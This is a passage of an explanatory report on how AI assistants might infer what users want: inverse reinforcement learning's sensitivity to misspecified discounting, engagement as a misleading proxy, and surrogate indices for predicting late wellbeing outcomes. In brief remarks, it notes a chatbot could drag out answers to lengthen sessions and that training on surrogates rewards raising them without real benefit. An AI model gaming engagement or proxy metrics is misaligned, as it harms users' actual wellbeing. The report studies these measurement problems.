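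Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but answer it with a precedent from language modelling. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. Linguists have good reason to think that sentences have a deeper, tree-shaped structure. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Yet models built around grammatical trees had predicted text less well than simpler models, or at least had not replaced them. Steinhardt and Evans suggested that the trees help only in statistically uncommon cases, so they hardly affect the score. Modelling long-term plans might have the same problem.

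Later language models weaken this precedent. Neural networks that take in thousands of words now predict text far better than n-gram models did, and they handle long-distance agreement well. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning recovered approximate grammatical trees from the internal activations of two networks trained to predict words. So deep structure does help prediction when the model is flexible enough and has enough text. By analogy, a large network trained on people's behaviour might learn to represent their plans because doing so improves its predictions.

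But nobody wrote the grammar into these networks by hand, and the older models with hand-written grammar did not come back into use. An IRL algorithm with an explicit reward function and theory of human planning resembles those older models. A network that learned about people's goals on its own would have no labelled place for them. The designer would have to find the right part of the network and then check it against what users really want, which is the expensive measurement that IRL was supposed to replace.

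The training data also differ. Books include the ends of their sentences and stories, so a network trained on them gets feedback on its long-range predictions. Chat logs usually stop before the exam, so they rarely provide that feedback. A modern language model could partly make up for this with general knowledge, an advantage over anything available in 2017. Its training data include many accounts of students revising, so it could guess a student's reason for revising from a single evening. But the guess would be based on what people usually want, so it would be least reliable for users with unusual reasons.

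Recent experiments give some support to the objection. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people plan over the whole future, while the researchers' version assumes limited foresight that varies with the situation. On episodes held back from training, their version raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 0.549 to 0.647 in the crossing task and from 0.629 to 0.718 in the driving task. A more realistic theory of planning can therefore improve prediction. But the crossing task lasted at most 30 seconds, and the planning depths in the driving task ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The two methods also inferred consistent rewards, so better prediction did not lead to a very different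 view of what people wanted. Kim and colleagues also cite work on route choice in which a model that looks ten steps ahead predicted at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon, so accuracy alone gave no reason to model the distant future in that setting.

Sometimes a wrong model fits badly enough that a designer could notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then fitted a model that assumed unlimited attention. Even after its rewards, randomness and discount rate were adjusted, the model could not capture the driver's behaviour. The 99-day example is more dangerous because the wrong model fits well.

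Even a model that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly could be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, including many hypothetical ones. Yet most people would draw on what they know about addiction and not conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge is easy to turn into formal assumptions. They mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after reflection, for instance after consulting experts or trying out the options. Those choices are probably better evidence of people's values, but they are rarer and take more effort to obtain, so relying on them brings back much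 of the original problem.

### Procrastination

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms usually treat departures from rational behaviour as random mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination, which isn't random, to show what goes wrong. Their simulated person, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns her a reward R later. Finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. If Alice were perfectly rational, she would do the task on day 1 if it was worth the effort, and otherwise never. Instead, she relaxes for eight days and does it on the ninth.

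Hyperbolic discounting can explain why people's preferences sometimes reverse as a date approaches. On this theory, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. The value drops steeply over the first few days and slowly after that, so an extra day of waiting matters more when the reward is close. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such reversals never happen under exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for each day of delay.

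Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after the work. If the tiny benefit of finishing early is ignored, Alice compares these values each morning:

- Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33.

So she relaxes, intending to work tomorrow, and the next morning she makes the same comparison. On day 9 she can't put it off any longer, so she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing. She values the finished task at two and a half times the effort it takes, but on the first eight days she seems not to care about it.

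Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of IRL on Alice's record. One assumed that she was rational apart from random mistakes. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the wrong conclusion, that she valued the task less than the effort of doing it. When she finished on day 9, it treated the whole sequence as highly random behaviour and its estimate of R went back to about where it had started, so a designer would have learned almost nothing from the full record. The other version allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

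Evans and colleagues had earlier built a model of this kind, which inferred a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, a simulated person ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model inferred a preference for donuts. Theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because it allowed for giving in to temptation. When 120 people saw similar routes, along with evidence that the walker usually preferred the café, they also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This suggests that people find the model's way of explaining such cases natural. But 0.59 is only slightly above even odds, and it depends on how likely random behaviour was assumed to be at the start.

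### How accurate the behavioural model must be

Researchers can keep adding human biases to their models, but no model of a person will ever be exactly right. Skalse and Abate have therefore tried to work out mathematically how much error IRL can tolerate. They assume unlimited data, so that any mistake in the inferred reward comes from the model.

Their 2023 paper compares what different behavioural models can guarantee:

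- An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption.
- An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policy if the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often in every situation.
- The Boltzmann algorithm will also rank all other policies correctly, but only if its one mistake is the value of β.

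The second guarantee covers people who are careless in many ways, as long as their most frequent choice is the best one. It doesn't cover Alice, who usually puts off a task worth doing, or Bob, if he would be better off not smoking.

None of these algorithms can guarantee the right optimal policy if it assumes the wrong discount rate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct rate may not lead to a nearly correct reward, although they had expected in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the functions rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to stay within any limit below 0.5.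 Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so in the worst case the inferred reward may be about as informative as one picked at random.

The proof relies on moving reward between the present and the future. For example, suppose someone can go straight to a destination or take a two-stage detour. We can turn any reward function into a second one by adding 950 to the reward for the detour's first stage and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for its second. For someone who discounts by a factor of 0.95 per stage, the detour is worth the same under both functions, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.95 therefore can't distinguish the two functions, whatever it observes. But if the person's factor is really 0.96, the detour is worth 10 less under the second function, so the direct route becomes the better choice whenever the detour was ahead by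 less than 10.

This is a real limit, because estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely and nobody knows a particular user's exact rate. The example is also a worst case. It needs a huge gain and a huge loss that almost cancel out, and an algorithm that favours simple reward functions might never consider it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards could restore some guarantees, provided the set still includes the true reward. For long-run wellbeing, that restriction would need care, because large losses followed by larger gains are common in life, as in studying or recovering from an addiction.

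Errors about how randomly people act are less serious. The Boltzmann model ranks policies correctly even with the wrong β, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound on the resulting loss that grows only with the square of the error. Small errors in the observed behaviour are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that two people can act almost identically while having opposite preferences. The simplest case is two nearly indifferent people who lean slightly in opposite directions, but the result holds more widely. Any finite record of behaviour contains some sampling error, so the algorithm may mistake one person's preferences for the other's.

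Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that even an exactly correct model of discounting is not enough to infer the values of people who discount hyperbolically. Their example is a person who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, and then enjoy the benefits. In the table, Person A has the rewards from the paper, and Person B is an added case.

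| | Buying a membership | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Person B | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A and B both value a reward at half its full amount when it is one step away and a third when it is two steps away, and both wrongly expect to stick to their plans. At the start, A values buying a membership and using it at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and B values buying one and then going home at 1. Once they have the membership, A values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, B also values it at −1, and both value going home at 0. So each tends to buy a membership and then not use it, with the same probabilities under the Boltzmann model.

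Without discounting, A would gain 13 by following through, while B would do better to skip the gym. An assistant that reminded both of them to exercise would help A and annoy B. It could not tell them apart from a record of these choices, no matter how long the record or how accurate its model of procrastination, but it probably could by asking them whether they want to get fit.

### When more use means less value

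Online platforms face a version of this problem when they treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study it with a mathematical model of a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

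In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user views items one at a time, and two systems determine whether they continue. System 1 is impulsive. It reacts only to the latest item and, with probability p, makes the user go on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2, which is thoughtful, decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. The user also gives up W per item, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's judgement as what the user really wants.

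The user is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then continues on impulse for another p/(1 − p). The expected length of a session, T, and its expected value to the user, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the platform, and it stays away if S would be negative. The table gives some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

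| Impulse to continue (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Items viewed (T) | Value to user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A ten-item session can be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and the average session length is the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, maximising session length leaves the user with exactly zero value. Every change up to that point looks like an improvement. If the platform goes any further, the user quits, which a company that took longer sessions as a sign of happier users would not expect.

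A second cause of trouble, besides impulse, is content that holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot could do the same by spreading a simple answer over several replies. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the longest sessions and the most valuable ones come from different content, at least one of these two causes is present. They also prove that if no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising use gives users nearly as much value as possible. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on the product.

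The model assumes that users can accurately judge what a visit will be worth to them, so the value never falls below zero. But someone who underestimates how long they will stay could end up worse off and still come back. The model also counts only the value of the session, not its effects months later. It can't be used to estimate how common the bad cases are; that requires experiments on real platforms.

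A company may be able to find out which case its platform is in by surveying a small sample of users after sessions of different lengths and asking how worthwhile the time was. If interest usually outlasts impulse (q is greater than p), the average value of a session will rise with its length once sessions are long enough. If impulse outlasts interest, the average value will eventually fall. Surveys produce far too little data to train on directly, but they can show whether longer sessions in the plentiful usage data are a sign of more value or less.

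## Predicting a late outcome from early measurements

A company that has followed some users for a year can check which early measurements tended to predict a good year, then look for the same signs among people who use a new version of its chatbot. Medical researchers have long done something similar. In a cancer trial, for example, they may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because waiting to see how long patients live would take years. Statisticians call such an early measurement a *surrogate*, and they call the change being tested the *treatment*, whether it is a drug or a software update.

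A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome, and when a treatment's effect on that prediction equals its effect on the outcome itself.

### How the surrogate index works

The method uses two groups of people, and researchers have the surrogates for both. In the experimental sample, they also know who received the treatment. They have the late outcome only for the observational sample, where they don't know who received the treatment. They may also have information about both groups from before the treatment, such as age or earlier wellbeing.

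Let S stand for the surrogates, X for the earlier characteristics and Y for the late outcome. The estimate takes three steps:

1. In the observational sample, fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. Its prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to calculate the index for everyone in the experimental sample.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated people from the average index of the treated people.

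If the model is linear and the experiment assigned the treatment at random, this reduces to

estimated effect = γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …

where τ₁ is the treatment's effect on the first surrogate and γ₁ is that surrogate's coefficient in the regression that predicts Y. A chatbot company would need to pay for a year-long follow-up once, to fit the index. It could then estimate the long-run effect of each new version from a week or two of data.

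The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: among people in the experiment with the same X, those who get the treatment don't otherwise differ from those who don't in ways that affect their outcomes. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: in the experimental sample, people with the same S and X have the same distribution of Y whether or not they got the treatment. The surrogates must therefore pick up everything the treatment does to Y.
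- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of Y in both samples.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the surrogacy condition in 1989. Nobody can test it with these two samples, because neither records both a person's treatment and their late outcome. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that the condition fails whenever a treatment affects the outcome through anything other than the surrogates, which is common in practice. Earlier researchers relied on comparability without stating it whenever they applied a relationship from one study to another.

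### A chatbot that improves mood

Suppose a company makes its chatbot sound warmer. The numbers in this example are invented, and all are in standard deviations. In a randomised experiment, the change raises users' mood in the first week by 0.10 but lowers their contact with friends by 0.05. In the company's earlier year-long study, the regression coefficients for life satisfaction a year later were 0.1 for first-week mood and 0.4 for contact with friends. The estimated effect is

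0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × (−0.05) = 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01

The index predicts a slight drop in life satisfaction, although mood rose. If the company had measured only mood, it would have expected a slight rise.

Suppose the warmer chatbot also leaves people less practised at solving their own problems. A year later, this has lowered their life satisfaction by 0.05 without affecting either surrogate. The true effect is then −0.06, six times the estimate. If the unmeasured effect had been +0.05 instead, the true effect would have been +0.04 and the estimate would have had the wrong sign.

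Athey and colleagues derived a formula for this kind of error. Leaving out X, the amount missing from the estimate is the average of

D(S) × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / (ρ(1 − ρ))

Here D(S) is the difference in outcome between treated and untreated people with the same surrogates S. The share of people who got the treatment is ρ in the whole experiment and ρ(S) among people with surrogates S. If you can reliably tell from the surrogates who got the treatment, ρ(S) is close to 0 or 1 and the error is small. But the warmer chatbot barely changes the surrogates, so ρ(S) stays close to ρ for everyone and the estimate misses nearly all of the −0.05. Companies that test small changes will usually have this problem.

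Errors in comparability distort the prediction less when effects on the surrogates are small, because the wrong coefficient is multiplied by a small number. They can still change the sign of the predicted effect. If the coefficient for contact with friends is really 0.1 among users of the new version, the predicted effect becomes 0.01 − 0.005 = +0.005.

The index also reduces the number of people an experiment needs. If mood and contact with friends are uncorrelated, the index has a variance of 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, compared with 1 for life satisfaction. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 27,000 people per arm instead of 157,000, provided the company knows the coefficients precisely. The sample is smaller because the index leaves out the 83% of the variation in life satisfaction that the surrogates don't predict. That variation is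 unrelated to the treatment if surrogacy holds, but otherwise it contains the part of the effect that the index misses.

### Six quarters of data in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. Researchers had assigned people to it at random and recorded their employment, earnings and welfare payments every quarter for nine years. For the experimental sample, Athey and colleagues used 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it, all from Riverside county, and set aside these people's late outcomes. For the observational sample, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and left out who had been in the programme.

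In the full Riverside data, the programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The table compares this with estimates from the early quarters. The simple estimate assumes that the average effect so far will continue. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls such an estimate an autosurrogate.

| Quarters of data used | Simple estimate | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
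|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 percentage points of the nine-year employment result. The simple estimate was almost twice the true effect because the programme helped most in its early years, and it needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the truth. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 per quarter, and the true gain was $249. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors, but in their employment results the standard error fell by more than that, from 1.2 percentage points to 0.6.

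This test was easier than it may seem, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the researchers had already observed. Those quarters account for about 2.0 of the 6.4 percentage points, which leaves about 4.4 to predict. The index's estimate implies about 4.1 for that part. That is still close, but a company predicting wellbeing at the end of a year wouldn't have already observed part of the outcome.

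Athey and colleagues also used the data they had set aside to check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, treated and untreated people with the same surrogates differed by only 0.4 percentage points in later employment, well within the margin of error. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the GAIN data: surrogacy is violated with two quarters of surrogates but not strongly rejected with six or more. But comparability failed its test. People in Riverside had employment rates 1.1 percentage points lower than similar people in the other counties, a gap of three standard errors. This gap may not have biased the estimate, because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

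Without the assumptions, the six quarters of data would have told researchers very little about the size of the true effect. If surrogacy might fail to any degree, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. If comparability might fail instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 percentage points.

The index can have a small standard error even when it is inaccurate, as the first row of the table shows. After one quarter, it had its smallest standard error, 0.3 percentage points, and its largest error, 5.3 points. Weak surrogates predict little of the variation in the outcome, so an index based on them varies little and looks precise. A company with only the early data couldn't tell from the standard error whether its surrogates were more like one quarter of employment records or six quarters.

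Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that predictions that are accurate in one study may not be accurate in others, and proposes examining how prediction errors vary across a population of trials.

### Nine development trials

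*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compares two estimates of each programme's long-term effect in nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, one from the late outcomes themselves and one from a surrogate index. It tests different surrogates, prediction methods and observational datasets.

The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and no prediction method avoided this. Bernard and colleagues suspect that the surrogates missed some of the ways the programmes helped people, and that errors in the prediction models added to the bias. The index was more precise, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the trials' own late outcomes. A trial would need about 3.7 times as many people to get standard errors that small from its late outcomes.

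Whether the gain in precision is worth the bias depends on the size of the experiment. If a bias of 0.05 and a ratio of 52% applied everywhere, the index would have a smaller typical error than the late outcomes in experiments with fewer than about 580 people per arm, and a larger one in bigger experiments. In the earlier example, the company had 6,300 people per arm, so its estimate would have a standard error of 0.018 if it waited for the late outcomes. More precision would not justify a bias of 0.05, which would be as large as the effect the company was looking for. The bias probably depends on the size of a programme's effect, though, so it might be smaller for minor changes to a chatbot.

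Bernard and colleagues also looked for ways to tell when the bias would be large. They found some evidence that it was smaller for simpler programmes, but it didn't seem to depend on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in the observational data. This is a problem for designers, because predictive accuracy is the obvious thing to check before the late outcomes arrive.

They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That makes sense for a programme that probably helps people in ways the surrogates miss, but it would be risky for a chatbot, whose missing effects could just as well be harmful. The index can also overestimate the effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes cases in which people who received one investment later received others, which also improved their long-term outcomes. An index fitted to such data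 attributes the whole improvement to the early surrogates, so it exaggerates the effect of a new treatment that comes without the later investments. The paper corrects for this by estimating the effects of the later investments separately, which requires records of who received them.

### When a better surrogate means a worse outcome

A surrogate can also give an estimate with the wrong sign, which is worse than one that is too small. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

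The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic example. Doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats well, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The trial's investigators first tested whether the drugs reduced each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats had decreased enough either to stay on the drug or to take a placebo.

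Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for these two drugs in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. A prediction based on extra heartbeats would have favoured the drugs. The way the investigators selected patients ruled out a failure to suppress those beats as the explanation for the deaths.

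One explanation is that the drugs themselves can cause fatal heart rhythms, a risk that the count of extra beats doesn't capture. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Some hormone replacement therapies lower LDL cholesterol, which normally goes with less heart disease, but increase heart disease in other ways.

Another explanation is that extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The same problem could arise with a chatbot if people in secure circumstances tend to be in a good mood and also satisfied with their lives a year later. Mood would then predict life satisfaction even if improving mood had no lasting effect, and anyone using the index would credit the chatbot with a benefit that came from people's circumstances.

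Surrogacy fails in this case even if the chatbot's only effect is to improve mood. Among users in the same mood, those with the new chatbot needed less good fortune to feel that way, so on average their circumstances are worse and they will be less satisfied in a year.

Averages can also mislead when a treatment affects people differently, as Tyler VanderWeele explained in 2013. Suppose a chatbot raises mood by 0.2 for 80% of users and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, an average gain of 0.10. If mood affects later life satisfaction only in the second group, with a coefficient of 0.5, the average coefficient is 0.1. Multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of 0.01 in life satisfaction, but the true average effect is 0.2 × (−0.3) × 0.5 = −0.03.

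Using more surrogates can make the prediction more accurate. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks, fitted to informative advertisements, where people who click are often interested in buying. If a company used clicks alone to evaluate a clickbait advertisement, it would overestimate purchases. Adding the time people spent on the website would probably reduce the error. The risk is greater when an AI system is trained on the index, because training favours whatever raises the surrogates, even if it doesn't improve the late outcome.

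### Weakening the assumptions

Several methods from 2026 relax parts of the surrogacy assumption. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider a company that can't observe the real surrogates, such as how satisfied its customers are, but has many imperfect signs of them, such as clicks and the length of visits. If k signs measure one hidden surrogate with independent errors of equal size, the index recovers this fraction of the true effect:

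kσ² / (kσ² + σₑ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the hidden surrogate and σₑ² is the variance of the error in each sign. A question with a reliability of 0.67, like the single question about life satisfaction, recovers 67% of the effect on its own, and five such questions recover 91% if their errors are independent. Five questions answered on the same good day share some error, which averaging won't remove.

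Lal and colleagues recommend keeping all the signs and using a method like ridge regression, which shrinks their coefficients to limit the influence of chance patterns. In simulations with several hidden surrogates, this worked better than selecting the ten signs with the largest coefficients, which did worse as more signs became available. In the GAIN data, the ridge estimate of employment in the ninth year improved as they added earnings and welfare payments to past employment. It also improved when they used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, but by then eight of the nine years had passed.

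The method still assumes that the whole effect on the late outcome passes through the hidden surrogates, and that the available measurements reflect all of those surrogates. For example, twenty questions about mood would measure mood very well but would not reveal a loss of contact with friends.

Hidden causes that affect both the surrogates and the outcome need a different approach. Hung and Chen (2026) study such causes in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, using data from Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They use earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict weekly earnings in the fourth. Trainees earn less while they are in training, so low early earnings may mean either that someone is building skills or that they are struggling to find work.

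| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Late outcomes from the trial | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Standard index with two extra predictors | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The extra predictors are whether someone had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. Adding them to the regression barely helped, because both are imperfect signs of hidden differences such as ability. The proximal method uses one to correct for the noise in the other. Its linear form predicts the certificate from first language and the other data, then uses this prediction to adjust for the hidden differences.

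The proximal estimate is close to the trial's result but less precise, so the usual gain in precision is lost. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. The two samples were also comparable by design, because Hung and Chen created them by randomly splitting one trial.

The method also needs other assumptions. The certificate must be related to early earnings only through the hidden differences, which is doubtful if employers ask for it. First language must not affect later earnings in any way that the other variables don't capture. The training must still affect later earnings only through the surrogates. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) relaxes this last condition by using past experiments and a second measurement that captures the part of the effect missing from the main surrogate. That measurement must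 be informative enough, and the treatment's effect must not vary across certain groups that researchers can't observe.

A company with a large archive of experiments can fit a regression that predicts an experiment's long-term average results from its short-term ones, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) does. Because the method uses averages, individuals can differ between treatments and experiments in ways that would violate surrogacy or comparability, as long as the averages follow the same relationship. The regression needs at least as many experiments as there are early time points, and typically many more. With daily measurements for two weeks, it needs at least 14 experiments that ran long enough to record the late outcome. Netflix and other large platforms may have enough for outcomes such as customer retention, but a chatbot company probably has no such experiments for wellbeing.

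Fan and colleagues start by assuming surrogacy, then calculate how the estimated effect changes as that assumption fails. Surrogacy implies that, in a group of people with the same surrogates, treated people are as likely as untreated people to end up near the top on the late outcome. With their method, researchers can instead assume that treated people tend to end up nearer the top or nearer the bottom. They set the strength of this tendency with Kendall's tau, a measure of association that is 0 when there is none. In the most extreme cases, treated people have all the best outcomes in each such group or all the worst ones, which gives the highest and lowest possible effects.

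Athey and colleagues stated that without surrogacy, the data can't rule out an effect of any size on an outcome that has no upper or lower limit. Fan and colleagues disagree, because the observational sample shows how widely outcomes vary among people with the same surrogates, and the treatment effect can't be larger than that variation allows. The resulting range of possible effects is finite but often wide.

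One application of the method examined a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to poor households. The data covered 854 households, and five measures of their welfare after two years served as surrogates for the value of their assets after three years. The possible effects ranged from a loss of $131.80 to a gain of $148.80. Under exact surrogacy, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it became a significant gain once tau exceeded about 0.032. Even a very weak leftover association between the programme and the outcome could therefore change the conclusion.

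The invented chatbot result is even more fragile. With equal arms and normally distributed outcomes, a tau of about 0.004 would be enough to cancel the predicted loss of 0.01.

The calculation still assumes unconfoundedness and comparability, and researchers have to decide which values of tau are plausible. Sometimes they can at least argue for its sign. Fan and colleagues suggest that smaller school classes are unlikely to reduce later earnings among pupils with the same test scores. If so, the ordinary surrogate estimate is a lower bound on the effect. A chatbot company can't make a similar argument, because the effects its surrogates miss could be good or bad.

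## What online platforms have learned about short and long-run effects

Large online platforms probably have more practice than anyone at predicting late outcomes from early ones. They can assign millions of users to different versions of a product and record what those users do at almost no cost. Sometimes they run an experiment long enough to see whether the early results last. *Evaluating for the long term* sets out what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities concluded from this experience at a one-day workshop. Their standard problem was to use only a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to the algorithm that ranks what users see would affect the number of daily users six months later. They noted that a company adjusting a chatbot may face a similar problem.

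Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. A company's long-run goal therefore reaches the algorithm in stages, which Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe. The whole company aims at something like revenue or daily users. Teams have 6 to 12 months to show a gain over a holdout group, a random group of users who don't get the team's new features. The decision to launch a single feature usually depends on an experiment of one or two weeks. Finally, the ranking algorithm orders items by a score such as

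score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

where each P is the predicted probability that the user will take that action and each weight w sets how much the action counts. Platforms often want the weights that keep users longest, but they have no agreed way to estimate them. Trying out every combination would take too many long experiments, and past usage data give biased answers.

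### How often the early result holds

Some effects reverse sign over time, starting positive and turning negative or the other way round. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider these reversals a common problem, and they thought published accounts exaggerate them because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

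The size of an effect changes over time more often than its sign does. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of playing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The most systematic public evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 1,098 test arms from 200 experiments with its personalization algorithms. The long-term outcome was a daily measurement averaged over the 63 days after a user entered the experiment. They predicted it from the first 14 days with a linear model:

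predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Y₁ is the user's value on day 1, and so on. They fitted the coefficients to data from either the same users before the experiment or a similar experiment. For each arm, they then checked whether 14 days of data led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) as 63 days.

The two conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also examined launch decisions, assuming that Netflix would launch any change with a significant gain. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the 14-day estimates, 79% also showed a significant gain after 63 days (the precision). These launches would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant 63-day gain (the recall), and none that turned out to cause a significant loss.

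The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most arms showed no significant effect, and a null result in both tests counts as agreement. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, and two months of data would show that 100 of them are improvements. If it decides after two weeks with Netflix's precision and recall, it will launch 65 of the 100 and drop the other 35, and it will launch about 17 changes that the longer test would not have supported. Those 52 differences in 1,000 decisions amount to about 95% agreement, compared with 90% if the company launched nothing.

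A company may still benefit from dropping a third of its good ideas if it can test more ideas overall. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more experiments would make up for the loss (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), and that two-week tests could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the original ones, that gains add up, and that running more experiments costs very little.

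Someone looking for harm would need a different number, the share of harmful changes that can be detected in two weeks of data. Under the study's launch rule, an undetected harm does no damage, because Netflix would launch only changes with a significant gain. But a company that switched to a cheaper chatbot model as long as no harm appeared could launch a harmful model without knowing it.

Like the GAIN test, this one was fairly easy, because the days already observed made up 22% of the outcome. But some of the 35% it missed may not have been real improvements, since 63-day results also contain chance errors.

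### Why a simple measure is hard to beat

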